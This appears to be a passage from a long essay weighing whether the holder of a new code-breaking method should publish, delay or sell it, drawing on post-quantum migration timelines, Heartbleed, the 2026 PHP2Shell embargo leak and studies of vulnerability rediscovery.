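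Nobody could carry out 2^69 steps at the time, and for years browser makers did little. In November 2013 Microsoft said that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017. Certificate authorities stopped issuing them to public websites at the start of 2016, and Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017. A month later, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

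Chrome removed support for SHA-1 nearly twelve years after the first attack on it. More than eight of those years passed before Microsoft set its date, and the removal came a little over three years later. Even then, some companies were not ready. In February 2016 the payment company Worldpay had to ask Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to allow some new SHA-1 certificates because it had not upgraded all of its card terminals in time.

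Post-quantum key agreement has spread much faster. Chrome turned it on by default in spring 2024. By December 2026 it protected 73% of human connections to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026) puts the share of Firefox connections at 52%. That is probably closer to the share for the whole web, because Firefox users visit everybody's servers, while Cloudflare's figure covers only a network it has upgraded itself. Even 52% is a lot for less than three years, and it was possible because browsers update themselves and a few companies run a great many of the servers.

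Signatures are far behind key exchange. Cloudflare's protected connections still use the old kind of certificate to prove a site's identity. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, describes a review by MITRE, a US research organisation, which found that suppliers were already shipping key exchange while signatures lagged.

### The dates that moved in December 2026

Until that month, most official timetables ran into the next decade. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* describes an NSA schedule for national security systems that runs from 2030 to 2035, and a NIST draft that would deprecate 2,048-bit RSA and the common elliptic curve P-256 after 2030. US federal agencies have until 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030*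 (Gayton, 2026) reports that Australia and the European Union are working towards similar dates.

In its December warning, the NSA said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but did not say which. Several cryptographers guessed P-256. That would matter because a little over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

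Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) set the firmest new date a day later. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys and will show a full-page warning to anyone visiting a site that depends on one. Mozilla is also moving away from P-256 but has set no cut-off. In June, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, planned to have its post-quantum certificates ready for production sometime in 2027. Its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) now sets a target of early February, without guaranteeing it. Cloudflare (2026) moved the deadline for its own migration from 2029 to 2027, and hopes to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI moved their migrations from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical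 systems finishing sooner.

Google's announcement left 102 days until the deadline. Hurst (2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*) counted 340 affected authority certificates, belonging to eight companies, and found that about 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on them. Google's own certificate authority, which Hurst founded, accounts for 15.2 of those 23 percentage points. Nearly all of these website certificates will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will get a replacement at an ordinary renewal and notice nothing. The authorities have to do the work, during weeks when most operations teams freeze changes.

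They can move this fast partly because the replacement is easy. Chrome will accept RSA or the larger elliptic curve P-384, which existing software supports. If a method broke those as well, the authorities would have to wait for post-quantum certificates, which were not yet generally available in December. Deadlines also slip. Tim Callan says on the podcast Root Causes that Chrome postponed an earlier certificate rule from June 2026 to March 2027.

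Even 102 days would be too slow if the holder of a method started selling on the day of the warning. On the worked example's schedule, the price of a key would fall to $50 million after three months, thirteen days before Chrome's cut-off, and an authority's key could easily be worth that much. A responsible seller would have to wait some months before the first sale, or refuse to break authorities' keys at all.

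### Months or years

The companies that set these deadlines write much of their own encryption software and can push updates to their own machines. Small websites can be almost as quick if someone else handles the job for them. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) says that EFF is preparing Certbot, its free program for managing certificates, to protect nearly 50 million domains. Let's Encrypt is cutting the life of its certificates from 90 days to 45, so automatic renewals can deliver a change to its users within weeks. Let's Encrypt (2026) announced in November that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is paying more than €1 million towards free post-quantum certificates, on the grounds that trust in the web "shouldn't depend on who can afford to upgrade first".

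A small firm may also have devices that nobody renews automatically, such as a card terminal, an electronic door lock and a router whose maker went out of business.

Hospitals and factories have the same problem on a larger scale. A scanner can stay in use for more than ten years and an industrial controller for more than twenty. Their owners usually can't change the software, the manufacturer may need a regulator's approval to change it, and a plant may stop for maintenance only once a year. R Street Institute's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in the United States*, a June 2026 study of critical infrastructure, was still urging organisations to begin making decisions, which suggests that many had not got far. Measurements of how long migration takes in these sectors are hard to find, so estimates tend to be based on how long the equipment lasts. One stopgap is to put an old device behind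 a gateway that adds new encryption to its traffic. This protects messages crossing the internet, but it doesn't stop someone from forging the signature on the device's next software update.

Banks have money and specialists, but they must also deal with regulators and decades of old systems. Ivezic (2026), in *FINMA Quantum Guidance*, reports that the Swiss financial regulator has set a date of mid-2027 for migration roadmaps. A bank that meets this date will have a plan at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish migrating.

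A well-organised state can move quickly. In 2017 researchers told Estonia that a flaw in the chips of some 750,000 identity cards would let an attacker work out the cards' private keys. The government suspended the cards' certificates about two months later and gave people until the end of March 2018 to update them, which they could do online. But Estonia was unusually well prepared, and its chips already supported another kind of encryption. Many poorer states have neither advantage. The tracker described in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions, so it has no entry for most countries. Some of those countries may have plans that Ivezic has not found. Their citizens will get new browsers at the same time as everyone else, but the systems in their tax offices and power stations will not update automatically.

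Cryptocurrencies have a different difficulty, because nobody can order their users to change. Bitcoin's users took about 20 months to adopt the Segregated Witness upgrade after it was proposed in 2015, and nearly four years to adopt another, Taproot. Neither upgrade required existing owners to do anything, but a new signature system would require all of them to move their coins. If 50 million owners each made one transfer and the network handled half a million a day, this would take 100 days even with no other transactions. Some coins will never move, including about a million that researchers attribute to Bitcoin's unknown founder. The other users will have to decide whether to freeze these coins or leave them open to theft.

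Under a price schedule, Bitcoin owners would know their exposure dates quite precisely, since anyone can look up how much an address holds. In the worked example, an address holding $1 million is exposed at month 20. Its owner could delay that until month 50 by splitting the money between a thousand addresses with separate keys, but hospitals have no comparable way to delay their exposure.

A hospital that a ransomware gang values at $1 million would also have 20 months, but its suppliers might spend 19 of them waiting for a validation certificate. A small firm worth $1,000 to an attacker would have 50 months, though it might need only two to prepare its website. The falling price therefore gives the most time to many targets that need little of it. Publication after 24 months would give the hospital four more months, but that is still far too short. All of the published timetables are much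 shorter than the life of an industrial controller.

### Messages that somebody has already recorded

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until he can read it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Warnings help only with future messages, because the sender can't take back the copy.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and z the years until someone can break the current encryption. If x + y > z, some messages will become readable while they still matter. A clinic that must protect its records for 30 years and needs five to migrate would have to start 35 years before the first attack. Delaying publication by two years helps the clinic only with secrets that stop mattering within those two years, so the delay is useful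 for a password or a takeover bid but hardly at all for a diagnosis.

How much a broken key reveals depends on how people used it. If someone has received encrypted email under the same RSA key for ten years, one result is enough to read all of it. In modern web connections, the two sides create fresh keys each time, usually with elliptic curves, and use the site's long-term key only to sign. A factoring method would let an attacker impersonate a site that signs with RSA, but not read recordings of these connections. A method for discrete logarithms would let him read them, though he would normally need a separate result for each one. At $1,000 a result, reading 10,000 recorded connections would cost $10 million.

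The paid service has an advantage over publication because it keeps bulk decryption expensive until the method becomes free, and some secrets expire in the meantime. But intelligence agencies probably hold the largest stores of recorded traffic, and they can afford to decrypt the conversations they care about most.

The risk from recordings also explains why key exchange has had priority over signatures. According to heise's *Post-Quantum without bloated handshakes*, Let's Encrypt was in a hurry to protect key exchange, while the industry could still prepare the change to authentication "calmly". That was sensible when the expected threat was a quantum computer some years away, because attackers could not forge signatures until it existed. If a method already works on ordinary computers, whoever has it can forge signatures now, so replacing them becomes urgent too.

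### Does a vague warning work?

The December warning was very vague. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which eight technology companies issued the same day, urges everyone to migrate as soon as possible but gives no reason. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects the week's hints but says "No idea" about how badly P-256 is affected. Yet several large companies and at least one small organisation changed their plans within three days. Aragon's *Caddy* (2026), a guide dated two days after the warning, explains that Triplebit, which runs privacy services, moved its web servers away from 256-bit curves.

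Some of these companies may have known more than the public did. Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses themselves, and Hurst suspects that Chrome's team knows something too. Mozilla set no cut-off, and it said it had no inside information, according to AsiaOne. This is only one example, but it fits what we would expect if people need details before they commit to a date. Everyone on this list is a technology organisation, and nobody could tell within a week whether the warning had led any hospital to act.

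Vagueness can also lead people to do the wrong work. Constantin reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told engineers to treat RSA as affected, but the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that RSA and P-384 looked fine as a stopgap. A company that believed Valsorda would switch to P-384 now and to post-quantum certificates later, while one that believed Prince might see little point in switching to P-384 first.

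Some developers have failed to prepare despite decades of warning. In a comment on Aaronson's *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing, recalls that Peter Shor published a quantum method for breaking public-key encryption in 1994. Bitcoin's designer chose a vulnerable system in 2009, Ethereum's did the same in 2015, and companies were still launching vulnerable products in 2026. Gidney concedes that the alternatives had no standards until 2024 and took more resources to run, so people had better reasons to wait than indifference.

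Nobody seems to have tried a visible price with a method this powerful, so there is only weaker evidence on whether it would have moved them sooner. A price list would have to name the kinds of key on sale, which the NSA left out. It would also give a security officer a date and a sum of money to show her board. Aaronson reports that some quantum-computing companies believe the "slumberers" in cybersecurity will not wake up until someone builds a machine that can break real encryption. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos model had that effect on people who had ignored AI hacking. But he also asks whether the companies' reasoning is "suspiciously self-serving", and one could ask the same about a seller's reasoning.

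By contrast, millions of servers still accepted 512-bit RSA keys when breaking one cost $75. A price schedule might even lead some people to prepare later. If a small firm can see that it has four years, a sensible manager will spend the money on something else for the first three. When thousands of firms do this, they will all want the same suppliers in the same few months.

Browsers finally forced SHA-1 off public websites by refusing to accept it, and Chrome plans to use the same pressure in March. A shop owner can ignore a $50 million price for her key, but she will notice when her customers see a full-page warning. The holder of a new method might therefore speed up migration more by privately convincing Google and Mozilla than by selling anything. Neither company can do much about a hospital scanner, because people don't connect to it through a browser.

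## What is the case for publishing at once?

If a holder privately tells Google and Mozilla about the method, their staff could fix their own systems or sell their bitcoin before anyone else knows. Immediate publication avoids this because a dentist, a bank and an intelligence agency can all read the method on the same day. Some will understand it faster than others, but none will have had months to prepare while the others knew nothing.

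Publishing at once also prevents the monopoly that worried Jøsang, in which the public has only the holder's promise not to use the method. A government that stole the method from her would have the same power and would have made no promise. Publishing gives the method to criminals too, but it leaves no single party with an advantage over everyone else.

Publishing at once lets defenders study the method itself instead of rumours about it. In July 2022 two mathematicians at KU Leuven, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, published a way to break SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on one processor core. This did no harm, because almost nobody relied on SIKE. Within weeks others had extended the attack and shown that the most obvious repair would fail. By contrast, the NSA's vague warning of December 2026 left experts disagreeing about whether RSA was still safe.

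Publication also takes away the best excuse for putting off migration, which is that nobody can carry out the attack yet.

Finally, publishing lets the good uses begin at once, which matters far more for P = NP than for factoring. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean nearly a million more deaths. The holder could prevent some of them without publishing, by solving drug designers' problems for them. But someone who wanted to break a bank's key could disguise that problem as an airline scheduling problem and submit it. To be safe, the holder would have to serve only people she trusted, and most researchers would have to wait.

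Delayed publication has some of the same advantages, since everyone hears the warning at the same time and knows that time is short. The case for publishing at once therefore depends on whether releasing the details immediately improves people's defences enough to justify giving those details to attackers. People who find flaws in software have argued about this for decades.

### Full disclosure

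Locksmiths were early to debate whether exposing weaknesses helps criminals. In 1851 the American Alfred Hobbs picked two famous British locks in front of witnesses in London, and critics complained that he was teaching burglars. The reply, in a book drawn from his writings, was that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them".

After a worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US government funded CERT, a centre that reported flaws to software vendors and kept the flaws secret until a fix was ready. Some vendors took so long that in 1993 frustrated users started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a flaw in full. Publishing flaws this way became known as *full disclosure*. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called it "information anarchy", after several worms exploited flaws that researchers had described in public. One of them, Code Red, infected about 359,000 computers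 in fourteen hours. But Microsoft had released the fix a month earlier, and the owners of those computers hadn't installed it.

Most researchers settled on a compromise of telling the vendor privately and publishing after a deadline. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero began with 90 days in 2014. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* defends publishing tools that attackers could misuse, but recommends telling the people affected early and allowing "generous time before disclosure". Elastic's researchers also published each attack with the best defence they knew of.

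### Does publicity produce patches?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models a compromise in which a public body sets a date for publishing a flaw. In the model, a vendor pays the full cost of writing a patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to take longer than would be best for everyone. Attacks increase after the flaw is published, which gives the vendor a reason to finish sooner. The best deadline is therefore usually earlier than the vendor would like.

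Suppose a flaw costs users $50,000 a day while only a few attackers know about it and $1 million a day once it is public. The vendor needs 60 days to patch it at its normal pace, or 30 if it hurries. Keeping the flaw secret until the patch is ready costs users $3 million, and publishing at once costs them $30 million. With a 30-day deadline that the vendor meets, secrecy costs $1.5 million. Given these patching times, immediate publication beats secrecy without a deadline only if the secret flaw does more than half as much damage per day as the public one. For immediate publication to beat the deadline in this example, the vendor would have to release the patch within a day and a half.

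Arora, Telang and Xu also consider users who can protect themselves before the patch arrives. Their ability to do so can increase the total harm, because it makes things worse for users who can't. After a factoring breakthrough, Cloudflare would be much like the users who can protect themselves, and a hospital would be much like those who can't.

Real vendors respond to publicity. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined CERT's records with those of SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A plain plot of similar data doesn't show this effect, possibly because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. The estimate depends on how well the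 researchers adjusted for such differences. The threat of publication also seems to work, since vendors changed how they handled patches when they faced a 182-day deadline. That favours delayed publication, which puts vendors under the same threat without giving anyone the means to attack in the meantime.

In another study, from 2006, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar used decoy computers to measure attacks. The decoys have no real users, so almost anyone who connects to one is looking for a way in. Flaws that were public and already patched attracted more attacks on average than secret ones. Releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

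Getting customers to install a patch is harder. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published attack code before the patch, criminals got a head start and companies showed no extra urgency about patching. The sample leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it doesn't show how often publishing leads to an attack. But the analysis suggests that publicity works better on the few companies that write software than on the many that use it, and migration depends on both groups.

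### Heartbleed

In *Should you reveal a P = NP algorithm?*, Fortnow uses Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, as the model for warning companies first. A visitor could send a server a very short message, claim it was longer (up to 64 kilobytes), and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords or the site's private key.

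Google had found the Heartbleed flaw by 21 March 2014 and fixed its own servers. Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai also had a fix before the public announcement on 7 April. Yahoo did not, and researchers were soon extracting its users' passwords to show that the flaw was real. A thief used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Advocates of immediate publication complain that it is unfair for some companies to have a fix before others know of the flaw, though telling everyone on 21 March would have left the customers of Google and Cloudflare exposed as well.

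*The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, has the best measurements. It estimates that the flaw initially affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Two days after the announcement, all of the top 100 sites were safe, but 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and nearly two months after the announcement 3% were still vulnerable.

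Site owners had to replace their private keys as well as install the patch, because an attacker might already have copied the old ones. About 73% of the vulnerable sites that the researchers followed installed the patch, but only 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those kept the same key, so a stolen copy would still work. Replacing keys is the step most like migration, and most owners skipped it even though this was one of the most widely reported security emergencies.

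The researchers searched recorded traffic from several networks and found no attacks before the announcement. Attempts began within a day and came from almost 700 addresses. Several weeks later, the researchers emailed the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable. Eight days after that, about 40% of those servers had a patch, compared with 27% of servers whose operators had not yet received an email. Many of the slow operators evidently needed somebody to tell them that their own server was at risk, which publishing a method doesn't do.

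### The PHP leak

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a web server. One let the attacker choose when a request ran out of memory. PHP then abandoned whatever it was doing and could later treat half-finished data as complete.

In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation admits that a developer saw the first signs of a flaw in PHP in 2024. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly because every proposal had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team made decisions by consensus. The foundation calls this "a structural failure". Supporters of full disclosure would have predicted it. But nobody had found a way to exploit the flaw in 2024, so publishing it then might not have alarmed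 anyone. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code, and the fix became the foundation's top priority.

The fix changed 390 files, and close to 100 vendors prepared to release it together on Thursday 22 October. Two days earlier, the secret came out in several places at once. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) lists an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an attack tool and a short video. Calif had published the video by mistake, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). One person who broke the embargo told Tom's Hardware that they hadn't known about the restrictions (*Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

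PHP moved the release forward to Wednesday at 14:00 UTC, but the software company Chainguard published fixed versions more than six hours earlier. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, and that his company had found the flaw in one night with an AI model and a basic prompt, knowing only that something was coming in PHP. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks Lorenc was wrong. A board member of the PHP Foundation replied to Lorenc that people were only probing. Barnes argues that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe protects nobody. The foundation also complained that attackers could study Chainguard's fix while everyone else waited for theirs.

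The leak left defenders with bad advice. The most repeated tip was to switch off a setting that helped against only one of the two flaws, and none of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the official advisory's preferred stopgap for the other. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix. AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reports that hundreds of sites went offline, including government ones. A holder who expects her secret to leak therefore has a good reason to publish first, since a full description would at least have shown operators which setting to change.

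Attackers did less with the news than many people had feared. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses trying to exploit the flaws in the first five days. Half sent only one request, although the known attacks need several. CrowdSec, whose software blocks such requests, knew of no confirmed break-in. Its explanation was that reliable attack code existed but nobody had published it. With an earlier flaw, React2Shell, the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

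Later news was worse. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks in late October, and on 4 November Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) ran under a headline about an attack that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

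PHP's developers published a description and a fix while the working attacks stayed private, which probably gave website owners several extra days to install the fix. A factoring method can't be split into a public description and a private attack in this way, because anyone who has the method can use it to attack.

### Arithmetic has no patch

Once the PHP fix was out, many owners could install it in minutes, but Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, because PHP no longer supports the versions they run. Migration takes far longer than patching. Publicity brought software vendors' patches forward by 29 days, but the same gain would make little difference to a factory that needs ten years to migrate.

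Immediate publication would also damage the system that delivers the replacement. If anyone can forge an RSA signature, an attacker can send a phone his own software disguised as the post-quantum upgrade. PHP users could rely on signed updates throughout October. They could also take a website down for a day, but a bank can't close for two years.

In two respects, a mathematical method is easier to keep secret than a software flaw. First, a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but replacing RSA with ML-DSA on a website reveals nothing about how to factor. Second, PHP's developers had to share the details of their flaw with close to 100 vendors so that they could prepare the fix, but people can stop using RSA without knowing the factoring method. Its holder could therefore warn everyone without sharing it.

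Some capabilities have no fix. Elastic defended publishing shortly after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. Convincing fakes exploit human perception, and Elastic pointed out that there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet. A delay might give schools and newspapers time to teach people what to look for, but no delay would be long enough to protect everyone.

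### Who keeps the secret?

Supporters of immediate publication can reply that if migration takes years, the secret has to last for years too. The PHP embargo broke after ten weeks, and a two-year delay would be ten times as long. Whoever held the method would have to be trustworthy throughout, and even an honest holder could be robbed or ordered by a court to hand it over. George Hotz (geohot) wants the method on GitHub on the first day, when the public wouldn't need to trust anyone because everything would already be broken.

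Trusting one person is still safer than trusting everyone, unless somebody worse already has the method. If a hostile intelligence agency had been breaking keys for years, publishing would do much less harm to its victims, and they would learn to stop using those keys. Security researchers accept a version of this argument. According to Lorenc, the usual guidelines let a vendor release a fix early once there is evidence of attacks.

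In the PHP case, people had some evidence to debate, because an attacker has to send requests to the victim's server, where a company like CrowdSec can count them. But an attacker does the factoring on his own computer, and if he uses the result only to read messages he has already recorded, the victim sees nothing. The holder of a factoring method might therefore never find out whether she was the first to have it, which supporters of immediate publication treat as a reason not to wait.

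But reading selected people's mail in secret is a much smaller harm than letting every criminal forge software updates and empty accounts. In the invented example, secrecy was worse than immediate publication only when the hidden damage was at least half as large as the public damage. A dissident whose government already had the method might be an exception, since she has the most to lose from the hidden attack. But even she wouldn't need the method itself. She could learn which keys to stop using from an announcement that proved the claim and named the broken kinds of key, without the method reaching governments that lacked it.

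## How long could a seller keep control?

In the worked example, the price falls for five years before free release, and the schedule works only if nobody else can break the same keys in the meantime. The schedule could end early if somebody else found the method independently, a thief stole it, or an employee leaked it. Outsiders could also work it out from clues in the service itself, since every sale proves that the method exists.

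### Rediscovery

If r is the chance that somebody rediscovers the method in any given year, the chance that nobody has rediscovered it after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 10% a year, there is a 59% chance that nobody has rediscovered it by the end of a seller's five-year schedule.

Nobody has measured r for code-breaking methods, which are rare, and the ones that nobody has rediscovered are still secret. The closest data concern software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used records of 207 flaws from 2002 to 2016, kept by a private group of flaw hunters they call BUSBY. They estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often separate people reported the same flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or OpenSSL. This happened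 with 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

The table applies these rates to the worked example, in which a $1 million key is exposed at month 20, a $1,000 key at month 50, and everyone else at month 60. The figures from Herr and colleagues are not strictly yearly rates, so the rows based on them are only a rough guide. The 50% figure is invented.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still alone at month 20 | At month 50 | At month 60 |
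|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all software) | 80% | 57% | 51% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 66% | 36% | 29% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% | 3% |

The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different groups of people who search for flaws. BUSBY's specialists, whom RAND treated as a stand-in for a state's hackers, kept their flaws secret and probably looked for ones that few others could find. The people who report flaws to Google or Mozilla, often for a reward, concentrate on the same popular programs. The results also depend on how duplicates are counted. An earlier version of the second study put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates after removing duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing software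 or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart also found that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, which is what a constant rate of about 13.5% a year would produce. Ablon warns in slides from Herr, Ablon and colleagues' *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rate depends heavily on the length of time examined. Brown, of Exodus, a company that sells such flaws, was much more pessimistic than either study's findings would suggest, telling Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that their average shelf life was closer to one year and the maximum was three. With that shelf life, a seller would have almost no chance of keeping control through a five-year schedule.

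All of these figures omit rediscoveries that are kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry more about a hostile agency that finds the same flaw and says nothing. A secret rediscovery would also be worse for a price schedule than a public one, because the schedule would continue unchanged and small firms would still believe they had years left.

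Two old secrets give some idea of how long a mathematical lead can last. In 1973, Clifford Cocks at GCHQ devised what became RSA, and academics reinvented it in 1977. IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a general way of attacking ciphers like DES, in 1974. They kept it secret at the NSA's request, and *The Coming CRQC Blackout* says that outsiders rediscovered it in the late 1980s. A seller whose lead lasted as long as IBM's could complete the five-year schedule, but one whose lead lasted only as long as GCHQ's would lose control around month 48. A seller's lead may be shorter than either, because it would have to advertise the capability and neither organisation did.

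### Thieves and employees

In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. About a month after one of these releases, the WannaCry worm used a leaked tool to spread around the world. Nobody has publicly established whether an outsider or an employee took the tools. Herr and colleagues note that attackers had already been using only one of five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against reading much into such a small sample, since nobody knows what else the NSA held. But the leak suggests a holder can lose a secret that no rival was close to finding.

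A factoring method might be only a few hundred lines long, so an employee could copy it in seconds. If ten people know it and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance that none of them leaks it in five years is 0.99^50, or 61%. If only two people know it, the chance is 90%. With ten insiders and a 12.7% chance a year that someone else rediscovers the method, the seller has about a 31% chance of completing the schedule.

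The holder could keep the method to herself and hire people only to take orders and deliver results. But then anyone who wants the method knows whom to rob, bribe or kidnap, and the method is worth more than any single key she sells.

### Clues in the service

A customer who buys the factors of a key also learns how long the answer took, and the price list shows which kinds of key the service can break. If a 4,096-bit key takes eight times as long as a 2,048-bit one, a rival will guess that the work grows as the cube of the key's length, and can rule out any method that scales differently. A customer could also submit specially chosen numbers, such as the product of two primes that are very close together, and see whether the answer comes back sooner.

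The holder can hide some of this by delivering every result after the same delay and charging the same price for numbers of any length. She could also accept only numbers that appear in real public keys, but this would turn away curious mathematicians and leave attackers and their targets as her customers.

The seller can't hide that a method exists. The researchers who found the flaw in Estonia's identity cards in 2017 announced their attack but held back the details. A commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* recalls that someone else reconstructed the attack within a week.

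Delayed publication has the same weakness, because it begins with an announcement. But rivals get no answers to study, and they don't learn how much money they could make. Selling secretly to one government, as the cypherpunks' 1993 note suggested, would give rivals fewer clues than either plan, but the targets would get no warning.

### Proving it without giving it away

A holder who factors a published RSA challenge number, or uses it to sign a statement, proves that her whole method works. Aaronson mentions a precedent from the 1500s, when mathematicians used contests with their rivals to show that they could solve certain equations, without revealing how.

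This kind of proof works only if the holder can already use the method. In 2026, Google wanted to announce an attack on elliptic curves that needed fewer resources than earlier ones, but it could not break a sample key because the attack required a quantum computer that nobody had yet built. It instead used a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true.

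Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs the program on 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program produced it. Such a proof is possible because each step of a program follows from the one before by fixed rules, which software can turn into equations that anyone can check. A reader can be sure that the answer was 5 but can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the secret was the design of a quantum circuit, which is the list of operations the computer would perform, and the program was a simulator that tested the circuit.

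### Google's hidden circuits

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curves about tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, since defenders need to know what resources an attack would take. This time, Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" from people he doesn't name. They worried that a code-breaking quantum computer might arrive within years, before some companies, especially hardware makers, could replace their encryption. Gidney put the chance of that between 10% and 50%. The compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits.

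At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that breaking a key on Bitcoin's curve would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made from hundreds of physical qubits, and a Toffoli gate is a basic operation that largely determines the running time. They calculated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could be enough, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. A machine that did half of the calculation in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key was revealed. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

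Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits because an attacker could use them as a blueprint. They published the computing resources the circuits require because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off migrating. They also wanted to offer proof because they thought an unsupported claim could do harm, since frightening rumours can lower a cryptocurrency's value. Babbush and Neven (2026) add in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google consulted the US government beforehand, and they urge other research teams to follow Google's example.

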